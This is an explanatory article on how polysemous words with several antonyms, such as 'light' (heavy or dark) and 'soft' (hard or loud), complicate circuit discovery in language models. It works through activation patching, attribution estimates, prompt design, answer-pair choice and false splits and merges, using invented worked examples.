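# Words with several contrast partners, and how they distort circuit explanations of language models

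## Words with several opposites, and how circuits are found

Many common English words have more than one opposite. The opposite of "soft" is "hard" for a mattress and "loud" for a voice. A language model asked only "What is the opposite of soft?" may therefore answer "hard" or "loud", and both are right.

The ambiguity complicates mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Much of this work involves finding circuits, small parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and looks for the parts that account for the change in output. With a word like "soft", the researcher must also choose which opposite to compare it with, and that choice can change which parts appear responsible.

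The blog post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* contains a small example of this problem. It scored components of 13 models by how often each one turned a word into its listed opposite, using 54 word pairs. The best component in Pythia-1b, a small open model, got a little over 60% of the words right. One of its errors was mapping "loud" to "soft", a valid opposite that was marked wrong because the answer key paired "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard".

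No published study appears to have run a full circuit search on the same ambiguous word twice, once for each opposite. The evidence on how much the choice of opposite distorts a circuit is therefore indirect and comes from related experiments.

### Contrast partners

A contrast partner of a word is another word that people contrast with one of its senses. "Light" has at least two, "heavy" and "dark". Linguists call a word polysemous when it has several related senses, and use "homonymy" when unrelated meanings share a form by accident, as with the animal "bear" and the verb. The distinction seldom matters for circuits, so "polysemy" can refer to both.

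Five frequent adjectives supply ten clear examples. Justeson and Katz (1995), in *Principled Disambiguation*, a corpus study of how nouns reveal an adjective's sense, listed these antonym pairs:

| Word | One partner | Another partner |
|---|---|---|
| hard | easy (a hard question) | soft (a hard mattress) |
| light | dark (a light blue) | heavy (a light suitcase) |
| old | new (an old house) | young (an old man) |
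| right | left (the right hand) | wrong (the right answer) |
| short | long (a short film) | tall (a short man) |

The list omits many contrast partners. For example, it includes "soft" only as a partner of "hard" and leaves out "loud", the second partner of "soft". Partners also don't match dictionary senses one-to-one. "Old" as the opposite of "new" covers several senses, while Justeson and Katz note that "short" in the sense of "inadequate" has no antonym of its own.

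In each phrase in the table, the noun determines the adjective's sense. A sense cue is any part of the context that does this. For example, "suitcase" in "light suitcase" indicates that the opposite of "light" is "heavy".

Contrast partners need not be antonyms. Circuit researchers often compare two names or two cities, which play the same role in an experiment as a pair of antonyms would. For example, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) contrasts "Mary" with "John" and "Rome" with "Paris".

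### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, at each token position and updates it in a series of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component takes its input from and adds its output to.

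Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, at the position of "suitcase", a head can give a high weight to the earlier position of "light" and copy some of its content across. The MLP then works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the output. A component's activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that it produces on a given input. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons in each, and LLaMA-2-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 in each.

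After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Only the gaps between logits affect the result, so adding 1 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. This makes the logit difference a convenient measure. If the logit for "Rome" exceeds the logit for "Paris" by D, the model gives "Rome" e^D times the probability of "Paris", so a gap of 2 makes "Rome" about 7.4 times as likely. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability partly because components add to the residual stream, and a contribution to the stream translates almost directly into a contribution to the difference.

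### Polysemy, polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemy is a property of words, while polysemanticity is a property of neurons or other units inside a model. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour for both.

Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore store many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions, and any single neuron would then help represent several unrelated concepts. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every concept. The hypothesis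 has still shaped the field's tools, especially the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

The two terms are easily confused when a prompt contains a polysemous word. Suppose a neuron is active on "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. Standard measures count two concepts and treat the overlap as superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), who tested models including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-70B, argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that the neuron may simply respond to the word "bank". They call a unit sense-blind if it responds alike to all senses of a word, and sense-selective if it responds much more to one sense than another. A sense-blind neuron for "light" could easily appear in both a circuit for "heavy"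 and a circuit for "dark" without helping to select between them.

### What a circuit claim asserts

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges show how information flows between them. A circuit is a subset of that graph. A well-known example, which Barez and colleagues use, is the circuit that continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small two-layer model, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the logit for C.

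The claim that these two heads form the circuit is causal and has two parts. The circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the model runs on activations from another input. Few circuits pass both tests and are also small. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same components recur across examples of the task, and specific, meaning that disabling it hurts its own task more than others.

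### One patching experiment in three runs

The main tool for testing such claims is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. The method is easiest to see with a word that has only one sense, such as "Colosseum", the example Heimersheim and Nanda use.

In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Colosseum is in" and saves every internal activation. The model favours "Rome", with a logit 4 higher than that of "Paris" (the numbers here are invented).

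The corrupted run uses the prompt "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the respect under study. Now "Paris" has the higher logit, and the same logit difference is −4.

In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the Louvre prompt again but replaces one activation, such as the output of the fifth layer's MLP at the landmark's position, with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual. If the logit difference is +2, the patch has moved it 6 of the 8 units between the corrupted and clean runs, a recovery of 0.75. The researcher repeats this for other layers, positions and heads, and those with high recovery are candidates for the circuit.

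The result is meaningful only if the two prompts line up token by token, because the patch goes from one position to the matching one. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which applies patching to antonym prompts, an item qualifies only if its query word and both candidate answers are single tokens and its two prompts have equal length. A middling recovery score can also be misleading. In the example above, a patch that only removed the model's preference for one city over the other would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately.

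Patching also finds only the components that behave differently on the two prompts. It misses components that detect English text or make a place name likely, because they behave the same way in both runs. If the corrupted prompt were an Italian translation of the original, patching would pick out the components that handle language, even though the landmark is the same.

The corrupted prompt can also remove a behaviour instead of redirecting it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the clean prompt gives the pairs Hot–Cold and Big–Small and then the word "Clean", for which the expected answer is "Dirty". The corrupted prompt replaces the pairs with House–Cold and Eagle–Small, so the examples no longer show opposites. The experiment measures how much each attention head's activation, averaged over clean runs, raises the probability of "Dirty".

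Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher does the reverse, running the Colosseum prompt, inserting an activation from the Louvre run, and checking whether the model loses its preference for "Rome". This tests whether the original activation was necessary.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore the completion, because "Peace" is still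 missing, so denoising finds only the neuron. If instead either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one of them has no effect, while denoising either restores the output. Real models contain backup heads of roughly this kind, although Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup compensates for only about 70% of the loss, so noising can still detect the original head.

### Attribution, the cheap estimate

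Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, few enough to test individually. But they also have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, which are too many to test this way when a task has a thousand examples.

Attribution replaces all those runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation in the corrupted run, a + δ its activation in the clean run, and M the measure, such as the logit difference. Patching gives the true effect, M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution approximates it by ∇M(a) · δ, the gradient of the measure multiplied by the change in activation. The gradient measures how fast M changes as a changes. One backward pass computes it for every component, so scoring them all takes only two forward runs and one backward pass.

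The estimate assumes that M changes linearly between the two activations. If M is flat near the corrupted value and rises steeply further on, attribution gives an effect near zero while patching gives a large one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the largest part of the error is usually ½δᵀHδ, where H holds the second derivatives of M, and that it comes mainly from nonlinear steps later in the network. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the component gives little warning of the error. They propose computing the error term directly and distrusting any estimate that is not much larger than it. Attribution is best used to draw up a shortlist, which patching then confirms.

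The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani ran two methods on the same tasks and models and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

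### False splits and false merges

A false split occurs when a researcher reports two mechanisms but the model uses only one. For example, a researcher might patch "light" once against "heavy" and once against "dark", find two sets of heads, and conclude that the model has two ways of producing opposites. This conclusion would be wrong if the sets differed only in the heads that register weight or colour, and the same mechanism produced the opposite in both cases.

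A false merge means reporting one mechanism where the model uses two. This could happen if the two circuits for "light" overlap heavily because both contain many units that respond to the word regardless of its meaning. The components that produce "heavy" and "dark" would be separate, but too few to affect the overlap score.

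## Writing prompts that fix the sense of the word

Prompts can cause a false split or a false merge. A researcher looking for the circuit that produces "heavy" from "light" needs prompts in which "light" can only refer to weight. If "light" could also mean "pale" in some of them, the results mix two behaviours that later steps may not be able to separate.

### How often the noun settles the sense

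Justeson and Katz measured how often a noun determines the sense of an adjective. They defined senses by antonyms, which suits circuit research, where the antonym is what the experiment measures. They left out fixed phrases such as "hard cash", in which the adjective has no meaning of its own.

To collect examples that fix an adjective's sense, researchers searched 25 million words of books and magazines for sentences containing one of five adjectives and one of its antonyms. They found 4,391 and kept the 1,487 in which both adjectives modify the same noun in separate phrases. In a sentence about old men and young men, for example, "old" has to mean the opposite of "young". The sentences they kept contained 1,535 such pairings, and the senses of the two adjectives matched in every one.

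Most nouns were used with one sense of the adjective. "Old" and "young" both modified "man" in 64 sentences, while "old" and "new" never did. Only four of the 61 adjective-noun combinations that occurred at least four times had more than one example of the rarer sense.

Sentences built around a contrast are unusual, so Justeson and Katz also drew 100 random sentences for each adjective and identified its sense in each by hand. In 473 of the 500, the adjective had one of the ten senses under study. Nouns with a statistically significant link to one sense in the first sample indicated the correct sense in 126 of these uses and never indicated a wrong one.

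A few general rules did better. One was that if "light" modifies a colour, its opposite is "dark". Another used grammar to determine that the opposite of "hard" in "it wasn't hard to find" is "easy", whatever the nouns are. The rules settled 348 of the 473 uses, or 74%, with three apparent errors. Justeson and Katz argue that those three, two of which involve "old wine", also fit the rules on a closer reading.

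| Word and partner | Uses in the random sample | Uses the rules settled | Pairings with the partner in the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard / easy | 69 | 66 | 14 |
| hard / soft | 20 | 14 | 43 |
| light / dark | 31 | 17 | 59 |
| light / heavy | 67 | 19 | 33 |
| old / new | 48 | 38 | 463 |
| old / young | 44 | 32 | 266 |
| right / left | 22 | 17 | 312 |
| right / wrong | 77 | 67 | 142 |
| short / long | 86 | 73 | 185 |
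| short / tall | 9 | 5 | 18 |

"Light" was by far the hardest adjective. The rules settled 36 of its 98 uses (37%), compared with at least 76% for each of the other adjectives. Colours and abstract nouns settle its sense, but most physical objects have both a weight and a colour, so "light food" can mean either, and a light suitcase could be a pale one. Verbs can help, as all five sentences in the corpus about lifting something light used the weight sense.

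The rules left 125 uses unresolved. Justeson and Katz could resolve 38 of these by working out the sense of the noun, which is often ambiguous too. An "old friend" may be an elderly person or a longtime friend. Other cases depend on the wider context. "Right side of" referred to a location 45 times, and the surrounding text showed that "right" meant "correct" in six of those.

These figures describe how people write and how two researchers read the results. They don't show that a language model uses the noun the same way, so each prompt still needs testing on the model.

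### Sentences that differ in one word

The prompts for two senses should be as similar as possible, because patching picks up every difference between them. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) presents a dataset built on this principle. It has 112 ambiguous words, each in four short sentences, two for each meaning. In most cases only one word changes. "Lamb" is meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb".

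The four sentences for each word form six pairs, which gives 672 pairs in total. The word keeps its meaning in two of the six pairs and changes meaning in the other four. Trott and Bergen used two dictionaries to classify the words, and counted 38 as homonyms and 74 as polysemous. They dropped three more words because neither dictionary separated the two meanings, including "novel", which can mean a work of literature or a physical book.

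Trott and Bergen then asked 77 people, most of them students, to rate how related the two uses in each pair were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median rating was 4 when the sense stayed the same, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for different senses of a homonym. On average, each person's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the mean of everyone else's. A simple classifier using only a pair's mean rating correctly identified whether the sense had changed 87% of the time.

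Ratings like these can identify prompts that people don't read as intended. But every word in RAW-C is a noun or a verb, so a study of the adjective "light" would need new sentences and new ratings. Relatedness ratings also don't record which opposite a reader has in mind. For adjectives, it would be more useful to show people each prompt and ask them for the word's opposite.

### A grid for "light"

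The smallest useful test set for "light" has two prompts, one with the cue "suitcase" and one with the cue "room". The first is "The suitcase is light. The opposite of light is", and the second replaces "suitcase" with "room". For each prompt, the researcher records the logits of both contrast partners, "heavy" and "dark".

| Cue | Logit of "heavy" | Logit of "dark" | Lead of "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
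| suitcase | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| room | 12 | 14 | −2 |

Each partner is the right answer in one row and the wrong answer in the other. A model may favour "dark" for reasons unrelated to the prompt, such as its frequency in the training data. This raises the logit of "dark" by a similar amount in both rows, so comparing the rows largely cancels the effect. Changing the cue from "room" to "suitcase" raises the lead of "heavy" over "dark" by 5, from −2 to 3, and a circuit should explain that shift.

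A researcher with only the "suitcase" row could not tell whether the model used the cue or would have answered "heavy" anyway. The same problem arises if the study tests "heavy" only with suitcases and "dark" only with rooms.

### Checks before patching

The cue must come before the ambiguous word, because most current language models are decoders, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The activations at "light" are therefore the same in "light suitcase" as in "light room". Later positions can combine the two words, but patching the activations at "light" from one prompt into the other would have no effect.

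Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used RAW-C to study how decoders handle ambiguous words. In the dataset, the cue for a noun comes before it, but the cue for a verb comes after it, as in "broke the promise", too late to affect the decoder's representation of the verb. They therefore used only the 504 noun pairs in their main analysis. For a later test, they rewrote the verb sentences with the cue first, as in "The promise was broken". They also separated the cue from the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb", because an attention head that always attends to the previous word would otherwise appear to attend to the cue specifically.

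English adjectives usually come before their nouns, so in most of the phrases that Justeson and Katz studied, the noun comes too late to fix the adjective's sense. "The suitcase is light" puts the noun first, which works for "light". The same pattern doesn't work for "right", which means "correct" after "is". "Of the two hands, she used the right one" puts the cue first, and replacing "hands" with "answers" changes the sense to "correct".

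The prompts must also line up token by token, as patching requires. If a model's tokenizer splits "suitcase" into two tokens but keeps "room" whole, a researcher could replace "suitcase" with a one-token noun such as "bag", then check that "bag" still fixes the sense of the word.

Next, the model has to prefer the right partner in both rows. If it answers "dark" for the suitcase, it is not showing the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain. Researchers can reasonably drop such items, but they should report how many they dropped, since a circuit found on the remaining items may not describe how the model treats the word in general.

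A word's contrast partners should be about equally frequent, because a large imbalance could make one partner easier to predict regardless of the cue. This is difficult with antonyms, since "heavy" can't be replaced with a rarer or more common word, but it helps to study words whose partners are more balanced. In Justeson and Katz's corpus, "light" appeared with "dark" 59 times and with "heavy" 33 times, whereas "short" appeared with "long" 185 times and with "tall" only 18 times.

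Finally, the researcher should record which partner the model predicts without a cue. Corpus counts are a poor guide. In the random sample, "light" had its weight sense about twice as often as its "dark" sense, yet it appeared alongside "dark" nearly twice as often as "heavy". "Hard" and "right" show the same reversal. A model could follow either pattern, so a safer test is to run a neutral prompt of the same length, such as "The thing is light. The opposite of light is".

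Suppose the neutral prompt gives "heavy" a lead of −1 over "dark". Then "suitcase" has moved the lead by 4, and "room" has moved it by only 1. The model gets the "room" prompt right mostly because it already prefers "dark", so there would be little effect to locate by patching between that prompt and the neutral one.

### Removing the ambiguous word

A prompt can pass all these checks even if the model ignores "light". Suitcases are often heavy, and the noun alone may make "heavy" more likely. To control for this, the researcher can keep the noun and replace the ambiguous word, as in "The suitcase is new. The opposite of new is". The model should answer "old", but the researcher still compares the logits of "heavy" and "dark".

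Suppose "heavy" leads by 2 in this control and trails by 1 in the matching prompt about a room. Changing the noun then moves the lead by 3 even without "light" in the prompt. The original shift was 5, so more than half of it could come from the nouns alone. A circuit for the whole shift might consist largely of components that link suitcases with weight.

Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021), in *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, found that context alone has a strong effect on WiC, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When they hid the word and left only its context, the language model BERT still got 65% right and people got 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

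Liu and colleagues also looked at cases where a person had filled the gap with a different word that changed the right answer. For example, one pair of sentences used "breed" in two senses, but the person guessed "type", which has the same sense in both. BERT kept its original answer in 7 of 11 such cases, which suggests that it relied mainly on the context. They had trained BERT on the task, including a separate version for the hidden-word test, so their results show that context alone can be enough but don't show how much an ordinary decoder relies on it.

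The measure of this reliance is (C − L) / (F − L), where F is the score on full sentences, C the score with the word hidden and L the score with no input at all. In a related test with English and Chinese sentences, BERT scored 71 on full sentences and 66 with the word hidden, while people scored 87.9 and 69. If L is 50, the ratio is 0.76 for BERT and 0.50 for people. The equivalent ratio for the invented "light" grid is 3/5, or 0.6.

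Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, showed that interpretability methods can point to different components when a model answers a factual question by a shortcut than when it recalls the fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know the fact, or may only be responding to a Swedish-sounding name. Of 1,209 prompts that earlier studies treated as recall, 510 probably involved shortcuts.

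They separated the two cases and applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to each. MLPs in the middle layers were most important for facts the models had memorised, while late MLPs at the last token were critical for shortcuts and guesses. A study could blend two mechanisms in the same way if it mixed "heavy" as the opposite of "light" with "heavy" as something people say about suitcases.

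The wording of a question can also trigger an answer by itself. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "was born in" with "London" regardless of the name. They counted a prediction as confident only if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question. Researchers could apply the same rule to antonym prompts, using variants such as "Light is the opposite of".

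Rivière and Trott suggest a related control that keeps the cue and replaces the ambiguous word with an unambiguous one, such as "marinated pork" for "marinated lamb". If the same attention heads respond to "marinated" in both phrases, they probably combine adjectives with nouns in general, not just with ambiguous ones.

### Example lists that suggest a sense

Many antonym experiments use few-shot prompts, which show the model several solved examples before the question. A list such as "hot–cold, big–small, light–" conveys the task without the word "opposite". The examples may also suggest which sense of "light" is meant. A model may treat "light" as a physical measurement and answer "heavy" after "thick–thin, tall–short", but answer "dark" after "bright–dim, pale–deep".

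No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect. The closest evidence is Justeson and Katz's finding that antonyms fix each other's sense when they occur together. For example, in a sentence about food that varies "from light to very dark", "dark" shows that "light" refers to colour. But that finding concerns a word's own antonym, and other pairs in a list may have a weaker influence or none.

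A researcher could easily test this effect by putting each list before the neutral prompt and checking whether the lead of "heavy" changes. In the main experiment, both cues should follow the same list of pairs from unrelated areas, such as "true–false" and "open–closed". The list should not contain "heavy" or "dark", because the model might copy them. Even a shared list can be a problem if it favours one sense so strongly that the other cue no longer changes the answer.

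### How many prompts survive

Strict requirements rule out many prompts. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, patched activations between two uses of the same word in three models. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences and be tokenized the same way. The model's next-token predictions for the two sentences also had to differ clearly, with less than 40% of the top predictions shared and a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 1.0. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

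Of 190 candidate pairs of homonyms, only 66 were usable for GPT-2 Small, 74 for Llama-3.2-3B and 86 for Qwen2.5-32B. Of 97 pairs for words that have gained new meanings over time, such as "mouse", between 25 and 36 were usable. A separate analysis without the position requirement, and with a divergence threshold of 0.5, kept 156 to 167 of the homonym pairs. Many of the homonym pairs were lost before any model was tested, since the published list of position-matched pairs has only about 110 entries.

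Each model ended up with its own set of words, so differences between models may partly reflect different prompts. The thresholds also tend to keep pairs with very different continuations and remove pairs where the sense changes more subtly.

The filter doesn't check why the predictions differ. "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards" passed for all three models, but they differ in almost every word, and "arm" is a noun in one and a verb in the other. The patching pair for "light", which passed for Llama and Qwen but not for GPT-2, contrasts "The bright light illuminates the room" with "The small light package arrives soon". At "light" in the second sentence, the model has processed only "The small" before it, so "light" could just as well mean a lamp.

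Some of the examples also put the cue after the ambiguous word, where it cannot affect a decoder's activations at that word. Scott and colleagues illustrate their method with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A decoder's activations at "bank" are identical in both, so swapping them would change nothing. The pair on their patching list avoids this by putting the cue first, in "The steep bank" and "The local bank". But the list for their analysis without patching includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which passed for all three models even though their activations at "pen" cannot differ.

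For antonyms, most of the losses would be nouns, because few adjectives have two clear opposites. Between 35% and 45% of the homonym pairs passed the patching filter. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 50 usable pairs of cues for "light" would need to write about 110 to 145, and more if the control without "light" ruled out some of the pairs that passed.

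## Choosing the answer pair and the corrupted prompt

Once the prompts fix the sense of the word, a researcher still has to choose two answers to compare and a corrupted prompt to patch against. In most circuit studies, the contrast partner determines both choices.

### Where the partner comes in

For the clean prompt "The opposite of soft is", a researcher who expects "hard" might use "The opposite of hard is" as the corrupted prompt, since its answer is "soft", and measure the logit of "hard" minus the logit of "soft". A researcher who expects "loud" would use "The opposite of loud is" and measure the logit of "loud" minus the logit of "soft". The two researchers would therefore patch between different activations and score the result with different answer pairs.

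In standard practice, the choice of answer pair is tied to the choice of corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) defines the logit difference as the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. This difference should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one, and a circuit has to explain the gap between the two values. The shift of 5 in the grid for "light" was such a gap.

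A public benchmark for circuit-finding methods uses the same pair of answers, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. It gives each clean prompt one fixed corrupted prompt, so that all methods face the same test, and scores a circuit by its faithfulness:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) is the logit difference for the whole model. For m(C), every component outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt, and for m(∅), every component in the model does. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's full logit difference, and 0 means m(C) is no higher than m(∅). The partner affects every term in the formula, so a circuit that scores 0.9 with "hard" could score much lower with "loud". A benchmark with fixed pairs would not show this difference.

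If two studies of "soft" report different circuits, the cause could be the answer pair, the corrupted prompt or a real difference inside the model. To isolate the effect of the answer pair, a researcher can use one corrupted prompt that favours neither partner, such as "The opposite of new is", and change only the answer pair.

### An exact relation between answer pairs

With the prompts held fixed, simple arithmetic connects the results for different partners. Let e(hard) be the change that a patch makes to the logit of "hard", meaning its value in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run. Define e(loud) and e(soft) in the same way. The effect of the patch on "hard" minus "soft" is then e(hard) − e(soft), and its effect on "loud" minus "soft" is e(loud) − e(soft). Subtracting the second from the first cancels e(soft):

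[e(hard) − e(soft)] − [e(loud) − e(soft)] = e(hard) − e(loud)

The right-hand side is the effect of the patch on "hard" minus "loud". The difference between a component's scores for the two partners therefore measures only how much more the component helps "hard" than "loud".

The relation is exact for every head, MLP and neuron. A transformer's nonlinear steps affect how a patch changes the logits, but the relation only adds and subtracts the logits afterwards. It also holds when effects are averaged over many prompts. It holds for attribution too, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The three estimates are therefore consistent with each other even when all of them are wrong.

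The only condition is that all three effects come from the same patch. If the researcher also changes the prompt from "The opposite of hard is" to "The opposite of loud is" when changing the answer pair, e(soft) has a different value in each study and no longer cancels.

A researcher who saves the three logits from each patched run can later compute the result for any pair of answers without running the model again.

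### Three invented heads

An example with invented numbers shows what each answer pair measures. The clean prompt is "The mattress is soft. The opposite of soft is", and the corrupted prompt has "new" in place of "soft". Patching head A adds 2 to the logits of both "hard" and "loud", as a head that produces opposites of "soft" in any sense might. Patching head B adds 1 to the logit of "hard" and subtracts 1 from that of "loud", which favours the sense that suits a mattress. Patching head C subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "soft", making the model less likely to repeat the word in the question. For simplicity, we assume that the effects add up and that no other component matters.

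| Head | hard − soft | loud − soft | hard − loud | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

Averaging over the two partners to avoid choosing between them hides head B completely, because its effects of 1 and −1 cancel. A researcher who averaged would report a circuit of A and C that works identically for both senses. This is a false merge, because the circuit omits the one head that distinguishes the senses.

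Comparing "hard" directly with "loud" has the reverse effect. Only head B has a score, so the result shows how the model chooses between two opposites but omits the heads that make either of them likely.

Many studies then divide each score by the total, to express it as a share of the behaviour.

| Head | Share of hard − soft | Share of loud − soft |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 80% |
| B | 22% | −40% |
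| C | 33% | 60% |

Head A adds 2 in both cases, but its share rises from 44% to 80%. Head B reduces the total for "loud", which makes every other head's share larger.

If the researcher keeps every head whose share is at least 35% in either direction, the circuit for "hard" contains only head A, while the circuit for "loud" contains all three heads. The researcher could easily mistake these for two mechanisms because the circuits have only one of the three heads in common. That would be a false split, caused mostly by dividing by different totals.

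### Measures that break the relation

The relation does not hold for shares, because each share has its own denominator. Head A's shares differ by 36 percentage points, yet its share of "hard" minus "loud" is zero. If the totals are published alongside the shares, a reader can multiply each share by its total to recover the head's contribution.

Probabilities cause a problem that is harder to correct. Suppose a researcher considers only two answers at a time and measures the probability that the model picks the first. Before the patch, "hard" and "soft" have equal logits, and the logit of "loud" is 3 lower. Patching head A raises the probability of "hard" over "soft" from 0.50 to 0.88 (a gain of 0.38) and that of "loud" over "soft" from 0.05 to 0.27 (a gain of 0.22). The gains differ by 0.16, even though the probability of "hard" over "loud" does not change.

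Subtracting probabilities over the whole vocabulary gives a different measure from subtracting logits. A head that adds equally to the logits of "hard" and "loud" multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the more probable word gains more probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Differences between log-probabilities avoid this problem because they equal the logit differences.

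KL divergence compares two complete output distributions. It has no equivalent relation because there is no answer pair to change and no common term to cancel.

### What each corrupted prompt isolates

Researchers use the answer pair to score the effect of a patch. The corrupted prompt determines which components can have an effect, since patching a component that produces the same output in both runs changes nothing.

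For the clean prompt about a soft mattress, the researcher can change the ambiguous word, the sense cue or the relation that the prompt requests:

| What changes | Corrupted prompt | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| The word | The mattress is new. The opposite of new is | Components that recognise "soft", choose its sense or produce its opposites |
| The sense cue | The voice is soft. The opposite of soft is | Components that choose between "hard" and "loud" |
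| The relation | The mattress is soft. The synonym of soft is | Components that respond to the request for an opposite |

If heads A and C behave the same way for mattresses and voices, changing the cue would remove them from the results, whichever answer pair the researcher used. Head B would stand out more. If it favours "loud" on the voice prompt by as much as it favours "hard" on the mattress prompt, copying its output from the mattress prompt to the voice prompt adds 2 to "hard" and takes 2 from "loud". Its effect on "hard" minus "loud" is then 4, twice what it was when the corrupted prompt changed the word, even though the head itself is the same.

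A circuit found by changing the cue is therefore a circuit for choosing a word's sense. It shouldn't be described as the circuit for producing opposites, because most of that circuit may behave identically in the two runs.

Changing the word has a different drawback, because it alters the spelling and grammar of the input as well as its meaning. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The method subtracts the model's internal state on one prompt from its state on another and lists the vocabulary entries that the difference most resembles. For two sentences that ended in "dull", one about reading a novel and one about watching a lecture, the difference resembled "novels" and "literary" in one direction and "lectures" and "students" in the other. When one of the sentences ended in "boring" instead, the difference after the first layer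 was about ten times larger, and word endings such as "ers" and "ly" dominated the list until the last few layers.

"Dull" and "boring" mean nearly the same thing, so replacing "soft" with "new" would probably add at least as much unrelated variation at that position. Changing the cue avoids this because both prompts then have "soft" in the same place.

Changing the relation in a prompt can isolate different things at different positions. Tuomi compared the model's states on "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is". At "Japan", the difference between the states resembled words for places in one direction and words for money in the other. One token later, at "is", it resembled "Tokyo" and "London" in one direction and "yen" and "dollar" in the other. The state at "Japan" reflected the kind of answer wanted, and the state at "is" reflected possible answers. Tuomi's method reads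 the states without testing what they cause, but the finding suggests that a study of antonyms should report results at "soft" separately from those at the final token.

The three kinds of change can also divide a task into parts. *Translation Heads* (2026) splits translation into parts, such as writing a sentence equivalent to the source, and uses a separate set of contrasting prompts to look for the most important heads for each part. A study of "soft" could do the same for recognising the word, choosing its sense and producing an opposite.

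Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching for a circuit with small changes to the prompt, which show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to depend on. A proposed circuit for answering "What is the opposite of soft?" should therefore pass a test in which the word, the cue and the relation all vary.

### Early evidence from names

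*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an early test of how much these decisions matter. Much of the test used a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". An earlier study had identified a circuit for this task, including three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output.

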